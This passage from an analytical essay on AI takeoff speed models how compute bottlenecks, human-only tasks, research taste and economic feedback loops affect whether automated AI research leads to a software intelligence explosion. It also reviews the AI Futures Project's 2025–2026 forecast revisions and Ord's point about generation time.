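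He conceded that the uncertainty about the effective limit was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would give more weight to dramatic outcomes. He wrote that the guess for better learning algorithms was "especially ungrounded" and came from asking various people how large the gains might be. But he maintained that the paper still had useful evidence about the size of an explosion. For example, he argued that ten orders of magnitude would be a very large gain compared with past software progress, which is a reason to expect r to fall below one before software improves that much.

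Davidson also tested a wider range by raising the upper limit on how much software could improve beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%. The chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

The reply about transparency is fair, but changing the inputs one at a time can't show whether the equations are right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues more broadly that claims about a software explosion rest on misspecified models as well as weak data. One questionable assumption in Forethought's equations is that more AI labour can always partly make up for a fixed supply of compute.

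## Compute and human work as bottlenecks

If AI labour can't keep making up for a fixed supply of compute, progress can stall even if r starts well above one. AI researchers could have far more ideas than they have computers to test them on. Or AI could do most of the research quickly and then wait for people to do the rest.

### How easily labour replaces compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. A company then uses about 20% more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5% more if σ is 0.5.

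Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build σ into research effort with a constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ equals one, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form that both Forethought and Ho and Whitfill use. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

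For a small example, give labour and compute equal weight and start both at 1, so that effort is also 1. Then hold compute fixed while AI labour grows:

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort, and the first tenfold increase in labour provides most of that gain. Every σ below one implies a ceiling on research effort, equal to compute × γ^(−σ/(1−σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches one. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times compute at σ = 0.5, 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. A σ slightly below one therefore still allows a very large burst, though not endless acceleration.

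### What σ does to the threshold

Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress explodes if compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. In the notation used here, their results are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β | rises towards λ/β |
| Exactly one | (1 − γ)λ > β | (1 − γ)λ/β |
| Below one | β < 0 | falls towards zero |

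In the last case, effort reaches a maximum and stays there, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

The three conditions follow because r at any moment equals λ/β times labour's share of research, which is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. In the Cobb–Douglas form, this share is constant. With σ at 0.5, it falls from 50% to 9% after a tenfold increase in labour and to 1% after a hundredfold increase. If λ/β is 3, r starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 after software doubles once. With σ at 2 and the same λ/β, a hundredfold increase in labour raises its share from 50% to 91% and r from 1.5 to 2.7.

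The next table is a new calculation of how this changes the window. It uses λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and equal weights for labour and compute in today's research, which gives the familiar r of 1.2 and p of 0.3 when σ is one. Software doubles every three months before full automation. Full automation then multiplies research labour by 900, as in Forethought's simulation. For simplicity, the pace stays constant within each doubling.

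| σ | Initial speed-up | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 4.1 years | 27 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times | 17 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 7.7 times | 3.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 27 times | 15 days | 16 days |

All four rows have the same λ and β, so σ alone changes the window from about two weeks to 27 years. A low σ lengthens takeoff by limiting how much the later growth in AI labour helps and by shrinking the initial speed-up. The initial speed-up shrinks because the same shortage of compute limits the gain from the 900-fold increase in labour. Varying r in the earlier tables did not change the initial speed-up. The two-week takeoff at σ = 2 should not be taken literally, since the model has no minimum time for an experiment.

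### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They used 27 annual observations from 2014 to 2024 and assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, σ is the slope of the line relating the log of compute per employee to the log of the wage divided by the price of compute.

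Compute prices fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies increased compute per employee by proportionally more. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two look like strong substitutes.

But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments to learn what works at that scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of their model, in which the input is the number of experiments the company can run near the size of its largest models. They calculate this number as research compute divided by training compute. More efficient algorithms don't raise it, because they increase the effective amount of both kinds of compute by the same factor.

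On this measure the price trend is reversed, because the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nonetheless spent a smaller share of their money on staff, as one would expect if researchers are of little use without experiments. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

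Neither version is clearly right. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed its estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, which shouldn't happen if the baseline describes research correctly.

The weakest data are those on research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assume it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The regression uses only relative changes, so an error by a constant factor wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would distort both estimates.

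This assumption weakens the near-zero estimate most. Holding the ratio constant also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so one of the two inputs never varies in the data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the almost perfect fit (R² of 0.98).

The other data are patchy too. Headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Restricting the sample to 2020 onwards lowers the baseline σ to 1.49, and adjusting the calculation of compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. A σ of 0.89 would still imply only a mild bottleneck, since with equal weights the ceiling on effort is roughly 300 times the starting level. In the same checks, σ in the near-frontier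 version never exceeds 0.13.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or use AI labour instead of people to make the experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

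### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The intuitive argument for a compute bottleneck is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Those experiments need compute, so beyond some point, having more AI systems to write the code doesn't help. But Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than economic estimates from other fields suggest. He concludes that there is a good chance that compute wouldn't slow a software explosion until its late stages.

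Better researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and test ideas on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu represent the benefit of testing on smaller models with a factor x. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. If x is constant, it doesn't affect whether progress explodes. But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, x grows along with software quality, which raises the ceiling on research effort.

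Their data also can't show whether smarter or faster researchers would need less compute, because companies could hire more researchers but not ones who think 30 times as fast.

The length of the window depends heavily on when compute becomes a bottleneck. In the last table, labour and compute are equally important today, so the jump in labour at full automation immediately makes compute scarce. If they are instead equally important just after full automation, when the first doubling takes eleven days, and σ is still 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes 6.4 months instead of 4.1 years, and a millionfold gain takes 3.4 years instead of 27. If Davidson is right that compute becomes a bottleneck late, a fast start is possible even with a low σ.

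Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical of a software explosion. GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Erdil and Besiroglu helped to develop at Epoch AI, sets σ at 0.61, according to Tadepalli. One range of estimates of σ for labour and capital in the wider economy is 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, that range would put the ceiling on research effort between 1.8 and about 100 times its starting level, so the ceiling is very uncertain even if one accepts the economic evidence.

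Besiroglu also argues that software progress depends on hardware because the two have improved at similar rates, both before and after the rise of deep learning and in other areas of software. That would be a surprising coincidence if they were independent. The argument has some force, but research staff grew over the same years, which makes it hard to tell which input drove the progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the three sceptics among those who think that a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back, an objection that doesn't depend on chips.

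A low σ is hard to reconcile with the history of the field if the scarce input is raw compute. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If σ were 0.5 and both inputs had equal weight today, labour's share of research in 2012 would have been at most about 0.01%. This implies that hiring more researchers in 2012 would have made almost no difference, which is implausible.

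Sceptics can avoid this problem by counting near-frontier experiments, whose number has grown far less than raw compute. But if that number has been roughly constant and σ is near zero, research effort has been roughly constant too. Yet software has kept improving at a fairly steady rate. In the law of motion, steady growth from constant effort requires β to be about zero, meaning that ideas have not been getting harder to find. So the evidence for a severe bottleneck doesn't fit easily with strongly diminishing returns. If returns do diminish strongly, either more labour has helped or useful experiments have become more numerous.

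Companies' recent decisions also suggest that AI labour is worth giving up some experiments for. AI researchers run on the same chips that experiments need. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). The starting share was probably tiny, so this is weak evidence about what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

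### How much to deduct for fixed compute

Most estimates of r don't use σ and instead deduct a percentage for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill deduct two-thirds, while Forethought deducts only a quarter because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown much. The same observation produces a σ near zero in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Forethought treats continued progress as a sign that labour can substitute for more experiments, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's regression, companies' growing spending on experiments counts as a sign that it can't.

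The table applies both deductions to several of the estimates. The last row starts from Forethought's median with every adjustment except the one for fixed compute.

| Estimate | r before the deduction | r after deducting a quarter | r after deducting two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers | 1.89 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| Computer-vision papers | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
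| Forethought's median | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.53 |

In two of the four rows, whether r is above or below one depends only on the deduction chosen. The language-model estimate stays above one if the deduction is smaller than 47%, and Forethought's does if it is smaller than 37%. Compute's true share of research could easily be above or below either value.

The choice of deduction also changes the window by years. If the first doubling takes eleven days and p is 0.3, Forethought's median gives a millionfold gain in 5.5 months with its own deduction and in about six years with Ho and Whitfill's. Strictly, a lower weight for labour should also reduce p and the initial speed-up. These two changes have opposite effects on the duration and nearly cancel, so the gain would still take a little over five years with Ho and Whitfill's deduction.

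A fixed percentage deduction is correct throughout takeoff only if σ is exactly one. If σ is lower, the right deduction grows as AI labour becomes more abundant, so a deduction of a quarter at the start could rise to nine-tenths later.

Fixed compute could also limit what better algorithms achieve once researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

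capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, and then have no further effect until the company gets more chips. The example reflects the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that past innovations mostly helped at large scale. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they already had.

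### Work that only people can do

Everything so far has assumed that AI can do all the research. Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, drops that assumption. Research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a growing share of them but never quite all:

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI research output per unit of compute = c × A^η

Here c is a constant. When the technology level A rises by 1%, the human-only share shrinks by μ% and AI output per chip rises by η%, where μ is the capability elasticity and η is the efficiency elasticity. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

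The tasks are complements, so σ, which now describes substitution between tasks, is below one. People concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do. As this remainder shrinks, each remaining task gets more human attention, and the ceiling on total research rises. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling is:

human researchers / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

At Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6. Automating half the tasks allows at most six times as much research as people could do alone. Automating 90% allows about 370 times as much, and automating 99% about 130,000 times.

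Progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing each by its right-hand side gives the two returns, estimated earlier at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The smaller one determines the outcome, because neither kind of progress can replace the other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly and the tasks left to people hold back research, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks. Total research is then limited to what all the people and AI systems could produce together, which has stopped growing.

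The estimates suggest that the human bottleneck weakens quickly. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold. This result doesn't depend much on how easily tasks can be substituted. Capability returns are still 1.35 when σ is set to zero in Tadepalli's formula and the other inputs are at their central values.

Human work becomes less of a bottleneck as software improves, because the share of work that only humans can do shrinks. With compute, however, a σ near zero ends the acceleration, because better software doesn't add to a fixed stock of chips.

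The result does depend on Tadepalli's assumption that AI can do every task that takes a person less than a certain time and none that takes longer. If the last human-only tasks are difficult for some other reason, such as needing good judgement about which ideas to pursue, AI might not be able to do them even with a longer time horizon. There is some evidence that AI is improving at this kind of judgement too. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

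A larger gap is that the model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In the 49% of simulations where software progress explodes, a shortage of that compute therefore never slows research.

Tadepalli also calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would be enough to rule out an explosion in the model. But a change that small mainly affects the distant future. With the usual D and p, it adds less than a month to the time needed for a millionfold gain.

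### Loops through chips and the wider economy

A takeoff that lasts years leaves time to build more chips. As compute grows, software growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of compute instead of falling to zero, even if labour and compute are perfect complements. The long-run outcome depends on how much AI can speed up the supply of compute.

In the network model by Davidson and colleagues, better software helps researchers design better chips, better chips let more AI systems work on software, and the resulting economic growth pays for more of both.

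A network of sectors can accelerate even if no sector would alone. As a made-up example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the absolute rate of software improvement by 0.9% and that of chip improvement by 0.2%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the chip rate by 0.9% and the software rate by 0.2%. If only one sector improves, its percentage growth slows, because each 1% improvement raises its absolute rate by only 0.9%. But if both improve by 1%, each rate rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. With many sectors, the equivalent of this 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, and growth explodes if it exceeds one.

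Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI and obtain a sum:

software loop + loop through compute and data for training + loop through compute for research > 1

The strength of the software loop is r, with compute held fixed. If r is 0.8, the two economic loops together need to contribute only slightly more than 0.2 for progress to eventually explode. In this model, then, an r below one doesn't rule out an explosion.

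Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for the software loop, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop, each considered on its own. These rough odds are judgements rather than model outputs. If they are right, the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest.

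In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. The reason is much the same as in Tadepalli's model, where slow tasks limit growth less and less if their number shrinks quickly.

The economic loops are also the hardest to measure. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Inside AI companies, the loop from better models to more chips is already at work, but investors pay for most of it before the revenue comes in. Local opposition could slow this loop. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in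 the first three months of 2026. A construction delay of a year or two would matter a lot to a six-year takeoff but hardly at all to one that software completes in six months.

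## The AI Futures Project's model and its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has built a model that includes diminishing returns, scarce compute for experiments, the gradual automation of human work, and a growing stock of chips. The model's parameters have other names, but their central values imply an r of about 0.8. Even so, about a quarter of its runs go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year.

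### Human years divided by a speed-up

The group's earlier forecast was simpler. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and split the rest of takeoff into three steps. For each step, they guessed how long a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed stock of computers would need. They then guessed how many times faster research would go with AI.

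| Step | Human-only time (median) | 80% interval | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

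The superhuman AI researcher corresponds to full automation. The first row leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them.

The median forecast for all three steps together was about a year. A rough calculation, which assumes that the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each human-year of work, gives a similar total, with median steps of about five, four and two months. By the same calculation, the interval for the last step runs from a day and a half to 1,700 years. The published 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

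Kokotajlo and Lifland used r only to calculate some of the human-only times. They inferred it from their own guess about the first step, not from data on software research, and used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. Both values imply strongly accelerating progress.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the separate guesses with one set of equations that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. It has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, which produces an "automated coder" that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. This completes the automation of AI research. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

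The model separates coding from taste because compute limits them differently. Coders carry out experiments, and experiments need chips. The model combines coding labour and compute with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, slightly below one, so there is a ceiling on what extra coding can achieve. The ceiling is very uncertain: with unlimited coding labour, research would go somewhere between 2 and 200 times faster. Taste has no such ceiling, because it multiplies the value of every experiment:

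research effort = research taste × experiments completed

A company with a fixed supply of chips can therefore keep speeding up if its AI systems keep getting better at choosing experiments. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an earlier informal statement of the idea, describes the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste can infer the next design from existing results without running new experiments.

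Software efficiency, S, follows the same law of motion as before:

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

The model measures AI's abilities by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by S. Each doubling of effective compute doubles research taste m times. If the stock of chips and the number of experiments stay fixed, only taste changes, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^m × S^(−β) = S^(m−β)

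Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The condition is the usual threshold with m in place of p, so r is m/β.

Lifland's central values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which makes r about 0.79. Forethought's median for the same quantity is 1.2.

The AI Futures Project reports a different number, b, which is the time one doubling of the speed-up from AI takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. In this simplified case, b = 2^(1/r − 1). The earlier formula for doublings of software also had p in the exponent, but p cancels here because a smaller p means that software has to double more times before the speed-up doubles. At the central values, each doubling of software takes 5% longer than the last. The speed-up doubles once for about every four doublings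 of software, so each doubling of the speed-up takes about 20% longer than the last.

The table converts b to r and adds a new calculation of the window. The window runs from a speed-up of 25 times to one of 2,000 times, the levels that the April 2025 forecast gave for full automation and superintelligence. The calculation assumes that the first doubling of the speed-up takes two months and that nothing else changes.

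| Case | b | r | Time to go from 25 to 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, higher value | 0.64 | 2.77 | 5 months |
| April 2025, lower value | 0.78 | 1.56 | 7 months |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 13 months |
| December 2025, central value | 1.21 | 0.79 | 22 months |

Lowering r from the highest value in the table to the lowest makes the window about four times as long. The increase is no larger because the speed-up only has to double about six times.

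### Where the values come from

The model discounts staff and computers before counting them as research effort. Twice as many coders working in parallel count as only 1.4 times as much coding, and twice the compute for experiments counts as 1.6 times as much. With these discounts, doubling both inputs produces 1.6 to 2.1 doublings of software efficiency. That range includes Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 from counts of language-model papers, but it is about twice their estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and computers. The value of β looks low because, taken alone, it implies 3.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort. The AI Futures Project calls its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive.

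The value of r fell between the two forecasts mainly because of m. The group used records of how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other skills to estimate how fast taste improves. The estimated rate was lower than the April forecast had implied.

To convert skill into research speed, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and that each standard deviation of skill multiplies this value by a constant factor. Answers from a survey of 12 people fitted this pattern within the human range, but nobody can check it beyond that range. If the pattern continues, a system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and takeoff depends on whether anything like that is possible. However, the model limits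 taste (how well a system chooses experiments), which slows progress somewhat before superintelligence.

The taste measure also leaves out some ways around a shortage of chips. For example, AIs doing research might learn to run each experiment with less compute, or to coordinate better than people do when many work in parallel.

### From a few months to a stall

In the fastest runs, AI goes from full automation to superintelligence in months. In others, self-improvement stalls, and AI doesn't reach superintelligence until the company has more chips.

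The published probabilities start the clock at the automated coder, before full automation, so they include the time AI needs to catch up in research taste. They stop it at a superintelligence whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland gave two sets of figures, one from the model and one that also reflects considerations outside it:

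| Automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

The median run takes about five years, compared with about two years in Lifland's overall view.

Most of the difference arises because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design, chip production and economic growth in general. Lifland thought these feedback loops could matter even within a year. He also thought they would often bring superintelligence within three years when software couldn't do so alone, so the three-year figure rises much more than the one-year figure. The other reason for the difference is that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Lifland thought unknown mistakes in the model were a reason to expect a slower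 takeoff, but gave them less weight than these two considerations.

In 38% of the model's runs, r exceeds one, which means taste alone would sustain acceleration. Since 43% of runs reach superintelligence within three years, at least 5% do so with r at or below one. Growing compute and better coding compensate for the lower r in those runs. Only 26% of runs reach superintelligence within a year, so at least 12% have r above one and still take longer than that. About 17% of runs have b below 0.7, which corresponds to r above 2.1.

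The time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to how fast AI taste improves, which helps determine r. But several other inputs could each extend that time beyond six and a half years, including the ceiling on what coding can achieve, the recent rate of software progress, how much a shortage of compute slows research, and how far an AI must surpass the best researcher before it also outperforms experts in other fields. The last of these changes how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent, but it doesn't affect r.

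Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for the date of automated coding, and also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff during 2026, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of particular parameters.

### Revisions in 2026

Early in 2026, the group mostly revised dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that continued, the takeoff that filled 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation lengthens takeoff by slowing everything in the same proportion, and it doesn't include a new estimate of r. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder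 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed how the model handles takeoff by adding a simulation of the leading AI system's training run. Because training takes time, very fast takeoffs became less likely, and takeoff became somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs. Forethought had also allowed for retraining, but this made almost no difference to its results. Ord argues more generally that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

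The same update raised some estimates of research taste, which has the opposite effect. An unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI research taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed. According to Halstead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments in preliminary results, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher relative to median | Implied r |
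|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.79 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.91 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 1.13 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 1.19 |

The slope is the number of standard deviations that AI taste gains in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. The last column is a new calculation that scales the December value of m in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the gap between top and median researchers, and keeps the other inputs at Lifland's December values. Kokotajlo and Halstead have their own estimates of those inputs, so the r in their versions of the model may differ.

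On these figures, three people who use the same equations disagree about whether r is above one. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, Lifland's value of r gives a window of about 15 months and the other two values each give about 10 months, so the disagreement changes the window by about five months.

Each forecaster again adjusted the model's takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo made it faster. Halstead changed both ends of the distribution for the time from the automated coder to "top-expert-dominating AI", which at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Halstead gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for this time, in case some research steps have to happen one after another. Each run also had a maximum, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited, to allow for faster chip production.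 These rules change the time between the two milestones without changing the returns to research.

### The November update

Less than three months later, the forecasts shortened sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

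All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Before the update, Kokotajlo expected it soonest and gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028.

These are forecasts of dates, and most of the simpler methods behind them estimate only when full automation begins, not what happens afterward. For example, one extends the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, and another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does.

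The forecasts nevertheless imply a short takeoff in many cases. The gap is less than a year if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a separate analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the group's median for top-expert-dominating AI as July 2027. These medians suggest a gap of around five months, although subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide, and the two may come from differently filtered runs.

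Lifland and colleagues kept the existing parameter ranges and discarded the runs that didn't fit METR's figures. This filtering can shorten the forecast takeoff without any new estimate of r. In the December 2025 model, early automation was correlated with fast takeoff, partly because some inputs increase AI's effect on research both before and after full automation. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower b than the April 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all runs. Selecting runs with fast acceleration before full automation probably favours high values of r in the same way. So the November update mainly changed the start date, but this correlation also made a short takeoff more likely.

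The correlation is open to doubt. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that takeoff might be faster if it started later, because companies would have accumulated far more chips by then. The filter also depends on the model's output for a period it had just predicted badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the poor predictions in both the parameters and the equations but reached no firm conclusion.

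*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the evidence behind the filter, arguing that faster experiments could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress in one model would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls that others had used to attribute the acceleration to AI. A sevenfold increase in each researcher's speed would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. In an OpenAI survey, by contrast, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI made researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but thinks the true effect was somewhat larger.

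Even if the 1.7 figure is right, it concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Superintelligence also requires expertise in other fields, where progress may depend on data that companies can collect only slowly. In the AI Futures Model, general ability follows from progress in AI research, a link that the group calls "very rough". Faster research at Anthropic is therefore no reason to stop expecting a long delay between superhuman AI research and superhuman ability at everything else.

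The LessWrong analysis estimates the effect of a related bottleneck. It divides research taste into two skills: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, and judging whether a gain on a measurable test has real value. AI can practise the first skill because large experiments give clear feedback, but feedback on real value is slow and easy to game. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If judgement about real value improves by only half a standard deviation per year of such progress, it arrives in February 2029.

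## The time each round of improvement takes

The equations behind r treat AI progress as continuous, with every gain in software immediately producing better AI researchers. In practice, developers first have to test the gain, train a new system and put it to work. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Ord gives a general reason to expect this, arguing that a singularity depends less on how much each round of improvement adds than on how short the rounds become. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

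### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord starts with the continuous case, where software at level A improves at a rate f(A). Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. Reaching infinity at a definite date requires more:

∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity, must be finite

Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The integral is the time A takes to reach infinity. Both conditions also require f(A) to stay above zero, so that progress never stops.

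In the standard model f(A) is a power of A, and any power above one meets both conditions. That is why lasting acceleration in that model always ends in a singularity. But f(A) = A log A meets only the first. Its growth rate, log A, rises without limit, while the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. So A takes forever to reach infinity. The solution is a double exponential:

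A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If A starts at 2 and grows at the rate f(A) = A log A, it passes a million after three units of time and 10^16 after four. Multiplying f(A) by log log A gives triple exponential growth, still without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm instead, so that f(A) = A (log A)^2, produces a singularity.

A rule like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Ord considers the range between exponential and singular growth narrow in continuous models, since a little duplicated work or a few harder problems would push growth out of it.

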